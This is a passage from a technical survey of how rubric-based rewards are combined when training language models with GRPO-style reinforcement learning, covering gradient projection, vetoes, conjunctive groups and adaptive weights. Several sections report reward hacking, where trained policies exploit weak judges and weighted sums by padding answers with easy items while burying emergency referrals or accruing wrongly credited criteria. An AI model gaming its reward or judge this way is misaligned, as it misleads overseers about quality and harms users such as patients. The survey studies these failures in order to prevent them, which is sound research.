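MO-GRPO and DVAO rest on opposite assumptions about variance, and either can be right. Ichihara and colleagues also ran a simulation with 50 possible actions and three noisy rewards, in which the reward with the highest variance was the noisiest. GRPO failed to learn from the other two or learned slowly, and DVAO would rank actions the same way as GRPO. But low variance is a good reason to give a criterion little influence if nearly all responses meet it and the judge makes occasional mistakes. A team can't distinguish these cases from the standard deviation alone. It could grade the same responses twice to estimate how much of the variance is noise, but would have to pay for the extra judge calls.

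### When gradients conflict

The rewards can be kept separate for longer by calculating one gradient per reward. Just adding these gradients achieves very little, because their sum is the same as the gradient for the summed advantages, apart from the effect of GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy. The benefit has to come from changing the gradients before adding them.

One such change is projection. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, which means that a small step along one would make the other objective worse. Projection removes the conflicting part. For gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ with $g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$, the projected version of $g_1$ is

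$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2,$$

which is perpendicular to $g_2$. Symmetric projection does this to both gradients and adds the results. If one objective has priority, its gradient stays as it is and only the other one changes.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 0) for accuracy and (−1, 1) for conciseness. The last two columns give the dot product of each update with each gradient, which approximates how fast the corresponding objective improves.

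| Rule | Update | Accuracy | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Symmetric projection | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy has priority | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The plain sum makes no progress on accuracy. Symmetric projection improves both objectives, while prioritising accuracy preserves all the progress on accuracy but makes none on conciseness. These results are guaranteed only for small steps on the batch used to estimate the gradients, so a larger step or different prompts can still make either objective worse.

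Projection leaves compatible gradients unchanged, even if one is much larger than the other. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) therefore adds a rule for this case. The rule mixes the plain sum of the gradients with a second vector, in which each gradient keeps its direction but has the square root of its original length. The second vector gets more weight the more closely the gradients agree, up to a quarter of the total. The method then rescales the mixture to the length of the plain sum. If one gradient is nine times as long as the other and their cosine similarity is 0.5, the rule reduces the ratio of their contributions from 9 to about 7.4.

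### What ORPG adds

Fang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on two tasks, with three training runs for each. For helpfulness and safety, two reward models supplied the rewards, and ORPG used symmetric projection. The mathematics task rewarded correct answers and responses of up to 4,000 tokens, with accuracy taking priority. The mathematics columns give average accuracy and response length over five benchmarks with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

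| Method | Useful | Harmless | Mathematics accuracy | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 | 60.69% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 | 59.35% | 1,392 |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 | 66.04% | 2,400 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 | 66.66% | 2,554 |

ORPG had the best scores for helpfulness and safety, but projection contributed little. Conflicts between gradients were rare, and the version with a plain sum of gradients recorded none. Removing projection lowered the useful and harmless scores by only 0.03 and 0.05. Removing the rule for compatible gradients lowered them by 0.38 and 0.19, a large effect for such a mild adjustment. Fang and colleagues used the same reward models for training and testing, so confirming that the responses are better would require independent judges. The useful scores of ORPG's three runs also had a surprisingly small standard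 deviation, 0.0004 compared with 0.028 for GRPO, which is another reason to replicate the experiment.

In mathematics, the untrained model had an accuracy of 65.52% and used 3,165 tokens per response. ORPG raised accuracy by 1.1 points and shortened responses by 19%. GRPO and GDPO shortened responses by more than half but lowered accuracy by about five and six points, respectively. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, GDPO scored higher than ORPG (51.9% versus 47.0%), so the choice between them depends partly on how much computation each answer can use.

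ORPG's rules for reconciling gradients account for little of its lead over GRPO in mathematics. A plain sum of separate gradients was already 5.4 points more accurate than GRPO, and the rules added only another 0.6. Both versions calculated length advantages among correct answers only, so a wrong answer got no credit for being short. This resembles the change that helped Liu and colleagues and probably accounts for much of the gain.

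### Gradients for a whole rubric

Separate gradients take a lot of computation and memory, because the algorithm has to calculate a gradient over all the model's parameters for each objective and keep it in memory until it can combine them. For a policy with four billion parameters, one gradient in 16-bit numbers takes up about 8 gigabytes. Fang and colleagues' mathematics run needed 175 GPU-hours for 100 steps, although they don't report how much of that went to the second gradient. Treating every criterion in a ten-item rubric as an objective would require ten gradients instead of two.

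ORPG also handles only two objectives. Fang and colleagues extend the rule for compatible gradients to more than two, but a complete method would also need to specify how strongly to mix the gradients and what to do when some pairs agree and others conflict. With three criteria, for example, the gradients for accuracy and completeness might agree while the gradient for conciseness conflicts with both.

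Combining gradients is also difficult when each prompt has its own rubric. A training batch mixes many prompts, and the third criterion for one may have nothing to do with the third criterion for another, so a gradient for "criterion 3" over the whole batch isn't meaningful. Calculating a separate gradient for every prompt and criterion would avoid this, but 64 prompts with ten criteria each would require 640 gradients. GDPO doesn't have this problem, because it compares responses only within a prompt and then needs a single gradient for the combined advantages.

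A team can make gradient methods more practical by grouping criteria into meta-classes that all prompts share. With HealthBench's five axes, the team would need five gradients per batch. But it would still have to combine the criteria within each class into one reward before calculating that class's gradient, so a response could still make up for a missed diagnosis with several minor facts in the accuracy class.

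## Minimums, vetoes and all-or-nothing rewards

Gunjal and colleagues told the models that wrote their rubrics to call a criterion essential if its "omission invalidates the response". A weighted sum can't make an omission invalidate a response. A response to the bicarbonate question can earn 0.62 without the essential items. Heavier weights on those items would lower that score, but every other item would still add the same amount to the reward whether or not the dose is right. A policy can learn to exploit this by earning reward from the other items while missing essential ones.

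### A policy that learned to compensate

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured what compensation does to a medical policy. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters using GRPO and the usual weighted sum, on rubrics that mostly had 20 to 30 criteria. They then scored the models on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of 34 criteria that physicians agreed on, which cover whether the response gets the decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, and a different model supplied the training rewards. On the physicians' criteria, DeepSeek's agreement with individual physicians was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65.

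Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that the response should not bury the referral in verbose text. When the researchers retrained the model and tested it during training, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after the first 50 of 300 steps.

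If the policy meets criterion $k$ with probability $p_k$, its expected reward is $\sum_k w_k p_k / \sum_k w_k$. Raising any $p_k$ by one percentage point increases the expected reward by an amount that depends only on the weight, however hard the criterion is. A reminder to drink fluids, which the policy can already write, can be worth as much as the right decision about emergency care.

The researchers checked this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

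### Judge errors and missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal but explained it differently. They calculated two rewards for the same responses, with the same rubrics and weights. The proxy reward uses the training judge's verdicts, and the reference reward uses those of three frontier models, so any gap between the two rewards must come from the judges.

They also calculated an exploitation rate every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the training judge had begun to accept since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three reference models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter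 of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

Using the stronger judge solved only part of the problem. When the frontier models compared the medical policy trained with this judge to the untrained model, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

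Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics lacked enough criteria against bad content. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, and only 9% was on criteria that checked that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is correlational, and each condition had only one training run.

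*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests aggregation more directly, because it changes how the criteria are combined and leaves their wording alone. This change recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The two explanations are compatible. If no criterion penalises rambling, the policy can ramble without losing points, and a weighted sum then lets the points it gains by rambling offset a serious failure.

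### Stricter rules

An all-or-nothing reward rules out compensation completely. The response earns 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. With yes-or-no verdicts, this is both the product and the minimum of the verdicts:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \prod_k c_k = \min_k c_k.$$

With graded scores, the minimum is less severe. A response with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.6. Improving its weakest quality increases the reward, but raising the 0.9 to 1 has no effect. The minimum also depends heavily on the judge's scale, since a criterion that the judge always scores low will usually determine the reward.

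A veto applies this strictness only to a set $E$ of essential criteria:

$$R_{\text{veto}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k} \prod_{k \in E} c_k.$$

A response that fails any criterion in $E$ gets 0. Otherwise it gets its ordinary weighted sum, so the remaining criteria can still compensate for one another.

Conjunctive groups are another compromise. The team divides the criteria into groups $I_1, \dots, I_M$, and a group counts only if the response meets all of its criteria:

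$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{k \in I_g} c_k}{\sum_g W_g}, \qquad W_g = \sum_{k \in I_g} w_k.$$

Here $c_k$ is 1 for a fault that the response avoids, and every weight is positive. The table applies these rules to the four-response example, with accuracy as the veto criterion. In the last column, accuracy and completeness form one group with a combined weight of 0.8, and communication is on its own.

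| Response | Criteria met | Weighted sum | Minimum or all-or-nothing | Accuracy veto | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | Accuracy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| y2 | Completeness, communication | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| y3 | Communication | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| y4 | Completeness | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the responses meets all three criteria, so the minimum gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The veto rewards only the accurate answer, y1, which gets an advantage of 1.73 compared with −0.58 for each of the others. Grouping makes things worse here, because y1 loses its credit for accuracy when it fails on completeness. No way of grouping these three criteria puts y1 ahead of y2, because conjunction requires every criterion in a group and can't give one priority over the rest.

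### Vetoes in practice

Some teams use a veto mainly against reward hacking. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, examined responses with suspiciously high rewards from early training runs and wrote a rubric that describes the tricks in them. They used this rubric as a constraint in later runs and report that it prevented sudden reward spikes and allowed longer training. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by yes-or-no checks against hacking and leaves general quality in the weighted sum. Honest responses should usually pass such checks, so this kind of veto will seldom remove the signal from a whole group.

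Huang and colleagues list three other non-linear rules, which they describe in words:

- Saturation-aware aggregation gives diminishing returns for doing very well on one dimension. For example, a team could count every score above 0.8 as 0.8.
- Pairwise interaction makes the value of one criterion depend on another. One way to do this is to add a term $v_{jk}c_jc_k$ to the reward. A positive $v_{jk}$ gives a bonus for meeting both criteria, and a negative one reduces double credit for criteria that overlap.
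- Reward shaping enlarges differences between good responses. Squaring the reward, for instance, widens the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 from 0.10 to 0.17.

These rules can describe quality more realistically, but each one adds numbers that somebody has to choose. For example, 20 criteria have 190 possible pairwise terms. Huang and colleagues raised the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B on seven open-ended benchmarks from 65.3 to 70.5, but this result compares their complete training method with the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much the aggregation rules contributed.

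Yu and colleagues apply a veto to essential content in tasks that involve images. Each criterion has a score from 0 to 1. A response gets a reward of 0 if it scores below 0.5 on one essential criterion, or at least 0.5 but below 1 on two. It also gets a reward of 0 for format violations such as repetition loops.

Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores within the rollout group before applying this veto, so whether a response is vetoed depends on what else the policy sampled. Suppose all the responses exceed the threshold on two essential transcription criteria. Only the best score on each criterion is rescaled to 1, so a response that scores 0.95 on both loses its whole reward if others in the group score 0.97. Conversely, if all the responses fall below the threshold on an essential criterion but their scores differ, the best one is rescaled to 0.5, which is high enough to avoid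 the veto if nothing else is wrong. The rescaling keeps some signal on hard prompts, but the veto no longer enforces a fixed standard.

The full method beat rewards based only on the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 visual benchmarks. The two approaches differ in their criteria, grading and aggregation, so the veto's contribution is unknown.

A veto can also punish faults instead of omissions. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, trained a vision-language model on about 50,000 examples with criteria for faithfulness to the image, consistent reasoning and instruction following. With the veto written out, their overall reward is

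$$R = v\,\big(\alpha R_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{rubric}}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between a correct final answer and the weighted rubric score. The factor $v$ is 0 if the judge confirms that the response commits a listed pitfall, and 1 otherwise. (A separate reward covers the output format.) The pitfalls are common hallucinations and reasoning traps. A made-up value in a chart can ruin an otherwise plausible answer, so a veto makes sense there, but leaving out an essential fact still costs only that item's share of the rubric reward. The rule therefore treats a listed error as more serious than any omission, which would be wrong for a medical answer that fails to mention an emergency.

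### Strictness costs signal

The more criteria a response has to meet, the more often every response in a group fails. Suppose the policy meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows what happens with an all-or-nothing reward and eight responses per prompt.

| Criteria | Chance that one response meets them all | Chance that the group has no signal |
|---|---|---|
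| 3 | 51% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% |
| 20 | 1% | 91% |

Real criteria are correlated, so actual rates will differ. A veto on one criterion has the same problem when that criterion is hard. If only 5% of responses pass it, there is a 66% chance that all eight responses in a group will fail. A weighted sum would still distinguish between those failures. Whether that is useful depends on the task. A complete answer with one wrong number may be a step towards a correct one, but it may also be more dangerous than an obviously poor answer.

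Conjunctive groups shift the signal towards criteria that the policy has nearly mastered. If criteria are met independently, the return on improving criterion $i$ in group $g$ is

$$\frac{\partial E[R_{\text{group}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_g}{\sum_h W_h} \prod_{k \in I_g,\, k \neq i} p_k.$$

If a group of three criteria carries 60% of the weight and the policy meets two of them 90% of the time each, raising $p_i$ for the third by ten percentage points adds 0.049 to the expected reward. If the policy meets those two only 20% of the time each, the same improvement adds 0.002. In a weighted sum with equal weights for the three criteria, it would add 0.020 in both cases. The all-or-nothing reward therefore gives the policy little incentive to meet isolated criteria, but it also provides very little training signal for a group that the policy mostly fails.

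Strict rules are sensitive to judge errors too. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of the criteria that a response meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect response has only a 54% chance of passing a rubric that requires all 20 criteria. Wrongly accepting a criterion can do more harm. If only one response in a group passes a veto, and it passes by mistake, the policy learns to repeat whatever caused the mistake.

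A judge asked for a single verdict on several requirements may also credit a response that meets only some of them. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to accept a criterion only if the response met all its parts. Even so, 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria they examined were compound ones that the response had only partly met. A team that needs every part to be met should therefore get a separate verdict on each part and multiply the verdicts together.

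### Does strictness explain the improvement?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that does use joint verdicts. Before training, a language model divides each rubric into two to five groups that follow the phases of a medical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, which is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels credit for the whole group. The judge returns one yes-or-no verdict per group, and the verdicts go into a weighted sum.

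The researchers compared this with several other rewards for the 4-billion-parameter model. The ± figures show the variation over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 ± 1.2 |
| Weighted sum with critical criteria tripled | 25.3 ± 1.5 | 32.0 ± 1.8 |
| Weighted sum with half the response limit | 27.1 ± 1.8 | 30.4 ± 1.4 |
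| Original criteria in conjunctive groups | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 33.8 ± 1.1 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 34.9 ± 0.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 ± 1.4 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 ± 1.8 | 35.1 ± 0.9 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 33.5 ± 1.2 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped. Tripling the weights of critical criteria didn't help either, but this was a modest change. Only 13.5% of the criteria were critical, so if all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have ended up with less than 40% of the total, and the others could still outweigh them.

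Every reward that didn't score each criterion separately raised appropriateness by about 9 to 11 points over the weighted sum. Strictness doesn't seem to be the reason, because ProRubric did about as well when the judge could give a group of criteria partial credit, and so did implicit aggregation, which gives the whole checklist a single rating. The researchers therefore don't claim that hard conjunction is the better rule. None of these rewards gives a few essential criteria a veto, so the table doesn't show whether a veto would work better.

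The single-group version is the closest to an all-or-nothing reward. In about two-thirds of its rollout groups, every rollout received the same reward, so those groups gave no training signal. It still matched full ProRubric on appropriateness, and its coverage was 1.5 points lower, which could be noise. Sparse rewards may therefore waste a lot of computation without ruining the result. Harder conditions could still do worse, as hard gating did when Lv and colleagues tested it.

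Even with ProRubric, appropriateness stayed 17 points below the untrained model's. The group scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the reward, and the trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Two language models judged the answers without a rubric, with opposite results. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's in 67%, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

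The weighted sum was also much less harmful outside medicine. It lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and raised it by 16.0 in writing. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of a research question, the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the weighted sum (62.9) than with ProRubric (61.1). Compensation is a serious fault when an answer's quality depends on one decision, but a less serious one when the user wants many useful points, none of them essential.

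### The Pareto-front objection

Another objection to weighted sums, from multi-objective optimisation, is that they miss parts of the Pareto front whatever the weights. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

Suppose a policy can write three answers to a prompt, which a judge scores for accuracy and conciseness. Answer A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.4, 0.4), so no answer scores at least as high as another on both criteria. If accuracy has weight $w$ and conciseness $1-w$, the rewards are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. Either A or B always gets at least 0.5, so C never gets the highest reward. If the reward is instead the minimum of the two scores, C gets 0.4 and the other two get 0.

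Whether this is a real loss depends on what the team values. If it cares about average scores over many responses, the policy can write A half the time and B half the time. Its averages are then (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives, so C is no longer efficient. Mixing any two policies gives averages on the straight line between theirs. If the policy can use any probabilities, the set of attainable averages therefore contains every such line, which makes it convex. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, every efficient average then maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights.

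This guarantee does not ensure that training will reach the best mixture. In the example, equal weights give A, B and every mixture of them the same expected reward of 0.5, so the balanced mixture is optimal, but training may settle on A, B or another mixture instead. A real network may also be unable to represent the best mixture, or the algorithm may fail to find it.

A user, however, usually reads one answer. Mixing A and B gives some patients a rambling correct answer and others a concise wrong one, and nobody receives the average. If $c$ is the vector of scores and $u$ measures how much a vector is worth, the two goals are

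$$u\big(E[c]\big) \quad \text{and} \quad E\big[u(c)\big].$$

The literature on multi-objective reinforcement learning distinguishes scalarised expected returns, which apply $u$ to the average scores, from expected scalarised returns, which apply $u$ to each response's scores and then average the results. The two are equal when $u$ is a weighted sum. When $u$ is the minimum, the mixture of A and B scores 0.5 on the first measure and 0 on the second, while C scores 0.4 on both. GRPO combines each response's scores into one number before averaging, so putting a minimum or a veto into its reward optimises the second measure.

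Mixing doesn't fill the gaps for individual responses, so the objection to weighted sums can be correct, but only if the scores are graded. With yes-or-no criteria, for any efficient response there is a set of weights that selects it, such as equal weights on the criteria it meets and a tiny weight on each of the rest. A rival with different scores could match or beat its total only by meeting all the same criteria and at least one more, in which case the first response wouldn't be efficient. In the four-response example, y1 and y2 are both efficient, and the weight on accuracy decides which one wins.

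So for an ordinary checklist, the Pareto front is no reason to abandon the weighted sum on any single prompt. The objection applies when a team first combines the criteria into graded class scores, such as one for each of HealthBench's five axes. A response that does moderately well on every axis can then lose under every possible set of weights to some response that excels on one axis and neglects another.

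## Weights that change during training

A policy learns some criteria faster than others. After a few dozen steps, a medical policy may write clearly in nearly every answer but still miss half the emergencies. The criterion for clear writing is then saturated, meaning that nearly all responses in a rollout group meet it and it no longer separates them. Clear writing still matters to patients, but the policy has little left to learn from that criterion. Adaptive weighting shifts weight during training towards the criteria the policy can still learn from.

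### Importance and usefulness

In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how far a criterion's importance differs from its current usefulness. They sampled groups of responses from two models before any rubric training, using 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and their own set of questions about images. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were saturated, and between 20% and 33% were dead, meaning no response in the group met them. The weights humans assigned were essentially uncorrelated with how much the verdicts varied, and about half of the most heavily weighted criteria gave no signal.

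They calculate that fixed weights put 45% to 51% of the weight within each category on criteria that can't change the policy. Each of these criteria adds the same amount to every reward in a group, or adds nothing, so GRPO cancels their contribution. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the effect of leaving less weight for the other criteria. Taking weight away from these criteria therefore does nothing by itself under standard GRPO. Adaptive weights can only help by changing the balance among criteria on which the responses differ.

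### Focal Reward

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, change that balance according to how much room for improvement each criterion has left. Their method, published in May 2026, does the following for each prompt:

1. A judge compares every pair of responses and scores both from 0 to 10 on every criterion.
2. The algorithm adds up the scores with the base weights $w_k$. The response with the higher total gets 1 point and the other −1, or 2 and −2 if the difference reaches a set threshold. A response's base reward $R_i$ is the sum of its points over all its comparisons.
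3. Each response gets a share $r_i$ proportional to $\exp(R_i/T)$, so better responses have larger shares. The researchers set the temperature $T$ to 10.
4. The saturation of criterion $k$ is $P_k = \sum_i r_i \bar s_{ik}/10$, where $\bar s_{ik}$ is response $i$'s average score on that criterion.
5. The algorithm multiplies each base weight by $(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^\gamma$ and rescales the results to the original total weight. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 2, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant.
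6. It repeats step 2 with the new weights and uses the resulting rewards for training.

Step 3 makes $P_k$ measure how well the better responses do. If they all satisfy a criterion, there is little left to gain from it, even if some poor responses still fail it.

In the four-response example, suppose the judge scores each criterion 10 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and that a difference of 2.5 counts as large. The accurate answer y1 and the complete but wrong answer y2 each start with a base reward of 3. The other two start with −5 and −1. With $\epsilon$ left out, the weights change as follows.

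| | Accuracy | Completeness | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Saturation $P$ | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| $(1-P)^2$ | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| New weight | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

With these weights, y1 wins all three of its comparisons by a wide margin, so its reward rises to 6 and y2's falls to 0. As with decoupled normalisation, accuracy counts for more because it is rare in this group, not because it matters more to the patient.

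### Results for three models

Huang, Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen models on 10,000 general and 10,000 scientific prompts, with eight responses per prompt. They used GSPO, which is similar to GRPO and calculates advantages in the same way. "Predicted" weights are importance weights that GPT-4o wrote in advance. The benchmarks include EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence.

| Model | Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | WritingBench | EQ-Bench 3 | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | Average |
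|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No training | 24.50 | 39.91 | 47.16 | 35.31 | 33.74 | 22.29 | 33.82 |
| | Veto rule | 35.84 | 40.70 | 50.92 | 40.42 | 34.96 | 38.27 | 40.19 |
| | Minimum | 40.31 | 37.18 | 50.81 | 39.16 | 35.90 | 40.18 | 40.59 |
| | Uniform | 41.22 | 48.06 | 53.52 | 41.78 | 36.05 | 40.31 | 43.49 |
| | Predicted | 40.86 | 47.48 | 52.71 | 41.24 | 36.55 | 40.65 | 43.25 |
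| | Focal, uniform base | 44.06 | 51.93 | 54.76 | 43.72 | 37.44 | 42.16 | 45.68 |
| | Focal, predicted base | 43.75 | 50.83 | 53.89 | 43.53 | 37.63 | 41.89 | 45.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | No training | 53.86 | 49.90 | 63.51 | 47.70 | 48.33 | 36.57 | 49.98 |
| | Veto rule | 59.41 | 52.47 | 65.41 | 50.49 | 50.23 | 44.20 | 53.70 |
| | Minimum | 56.83 | 56.24 | 64.97 | 49.68 | 50.08 | 45.93 | 53.96 |
| | Uniform | 69.94 | 60.12 | 67.61 | 52.37 | 51.06 | 46.98 | 58.01 |
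| | Predicted | 71.81 | 60.23 | 68.04 | 53.07 | 51.31 | 47.37 | 58.64 |
| | Focal, uniform base | 74.15 | 59.83 | 70.50 | 54.69 | 52.15 | 48.81 | 60.02 |
| | Focal, predicted base | 73.96 | 60.47 | 70.24 | 54.38 | 52.21 | 48.50 | 59.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | No training | 63.36 | 55.26 | 64.76 | 51.80 | 51.10 | 40.26 | 54.42 |
| | Veto rule | 57.49 | 74.80 | 69.79 | 56.42 | 55.43 | 54.38 | 61.38 |
| | Minimum | 61.12 | 72.19 | 70.31 | 55.20 | 54.47 | 54.53 | 61.30 |
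| | Uniform | 73.61 | 79.16 | 71.77 | 57.26 | 55.74 | 55.29 | 65.47 |
| | Predicted | 75.63 | 80.21 | 72.05 | 58.13 | 56.22 | 55.95 | 66.36 |
| | Focal, uniform base | 76.87 | 83.99 | 73.92 | 58.98 | 57.04 | 56.67 | 67.91 |
| | Focal, predicted base | 77.59 | 88.69 | 73.38 | 59.03 | 57.07 | 57.39 | 68.86 |

Focal weights raised the average score by 1.3 to 2.5 points over fixed weights set to the same initial values, and scored higher in 35 of the 36 individual comparisons. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. The largest average gain, for Qwen3-30B-A3B with predicted weights, depends heavily on Arena-Hard, which rose by 8.5 points while the other five benchmarks rose by 1.3 on average.

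Results with uniform and predicted weights were within 0.9 points of each other, so GPT-4o's estimates of importance made little difference here. Both weightings beat the veto and the minimum by 2.7 to 5.1 points, so strict rules seem a poor default for general tasks.

Focal weights helped most on hard criteria, as intended. Huang, Zhao and colleagues called a criterion hard if the untrained model averaged below 5 out of 10 on it, and easy if it averaged above 8.5. Across the three models and two subject areas, focal weights raised the pass rate on hard criteria by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with fixed weights, and changed the pass rate on easy ones by less than 1 point. Responses were also 17% to 32% shorter. In one test, this cut the average time for a training step from 282 to 175 seconds, while the reweighting itself added only 36 milliseconds.

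Two further experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used the four general benchmarks, where uniform weights averaged 46.1 and focal weights 48.6. Calculating focal weights once and then freezing them gave an average of 46.0, so the benefit seems to depend on adapting the weights during training. The average was 46.7 when the weights kept adapting but all responses had equal shares in step 3. Unequal shares are a mild adjustment, so it is surprising that they account for most of the gain, and this result especially needs repeating.

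All the focal and fixed-weight versions used pairwise scores, so the comparison isolates the weights fairly well. But with pairwise rewards, focal weights also help by pushing more comparisons to the threshold in step 2, because moving weight from criteria with similar scores to criteria with different scores widens the gaps between totals. About 10% of the outcomes moved from 1 to 2 and another 10% from −1 to −2. A fixed-weight run with a lower threshold would show how much of the gain comes from these more decisive comparisons. A team that uses separate yes-or-no verdicts has no such threshold and may gain less from focal weights.

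### Contrast between responses

Tyagi and colleagues' own method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria on which the current responses disagree. After each pass through the data, it calculates the standard deviation $g_j$ of the verdicts on each criterion and divides it by the weighted average $\bar g$ for criteria of the same category. The next time the prompt comes up, the method multiplies the human weight by a factor that moves gradually towards

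$$\text{clip}\big((1-\lambda) + \lambda\, g_j/\bar g,\ \alpha_{\min},\ \alpha_{\max}\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment and clipping keeps the factor between two limits. The weights in each category are then rescaled to sum to 1, and every category gets an equal share of the reward.

Suppose the accuracy category has two equally weighted criteria, one that no response meets and one that half of them meet. With $\lambda = 1$ and limits of 0.5 and 1.5, the second criterion's share of the category rises from 50% to 75%. Accuracy then has 1.5 times its previous influence relative to the other categories, so taking weight away from the first criterion changes the update in this case.

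POW3R gives each category an equal share of the weight. This is a more drastic choice, because it preserves people's judgement of importance within a category but discards how much more they value one category than another. In the four-response example, each criterion belongs to a different category, so each gets a third of the weight regardless of contrast. The wrong answer y2 then scores 0.67, while the accurate answer y1 scores 0.33.

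Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on each of their two datasets, three times per method. POW3R came first in 24 of 30 comparisons against an all-or-nothing reward, an ordinary weighted sum and fixed weights with equal category shares. It reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The final tests used a stronger judge and a fixed scoring rule, so the changing reward alone doesn't explain the improvement.

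There is a theoretical objection to weighting by contrast. A criterion's influence in a weighted sum already grows with its standard deviation, so multiplying its weight by that standard deviation counts contrast twice. The item response model of Yazdani and colleagues even favours the opposite adjustment. To distinguish responses of slightly different quality, its most informative weight for a criterion is proportional to

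$$\frac{a_j\,\phi(u_j)}{P_j(1-P_j)}, \qquad u_j = a_j(z-b_j),$$

where $P_j$ is the chance that a response of quality $z$ passes and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. With equal discriminations, a criterion that 2% of such responses pass should get about 1.5 times the weight of one that half of them pass, because a rare success is stronger evidence of quality. POW3R's contrast measure would give it about 0.3 times the weight before blending and clipping. The model does support changing weights in general, since no fixed set is best at every level of quality. But it assumes that all the criteria measure one quality, and a judge that sometimes passes bad responses at random would make rare successes much less informative.

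### Progress, relative spread and hypervolume

*SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights according to learning progress instead. It scores every response on eight qualities, such as correctness and fluency, and tracks a running mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for each. Every four steps, it calculates $Q_k$, the gain in $\mu_k - \beta\sigma_k$, so an improvement in the mean counts for less if the scores also become more variable. Each new weight is proportional to $w_k\exp(\eta Q_k)$, where $w_k$ is the current weight and $\eta = 3$. If eight qualities have equal weights and $Q_k$ is 0.1 for one and zero for the rest, that quality's weight rises from 12.5% to 16.2%.

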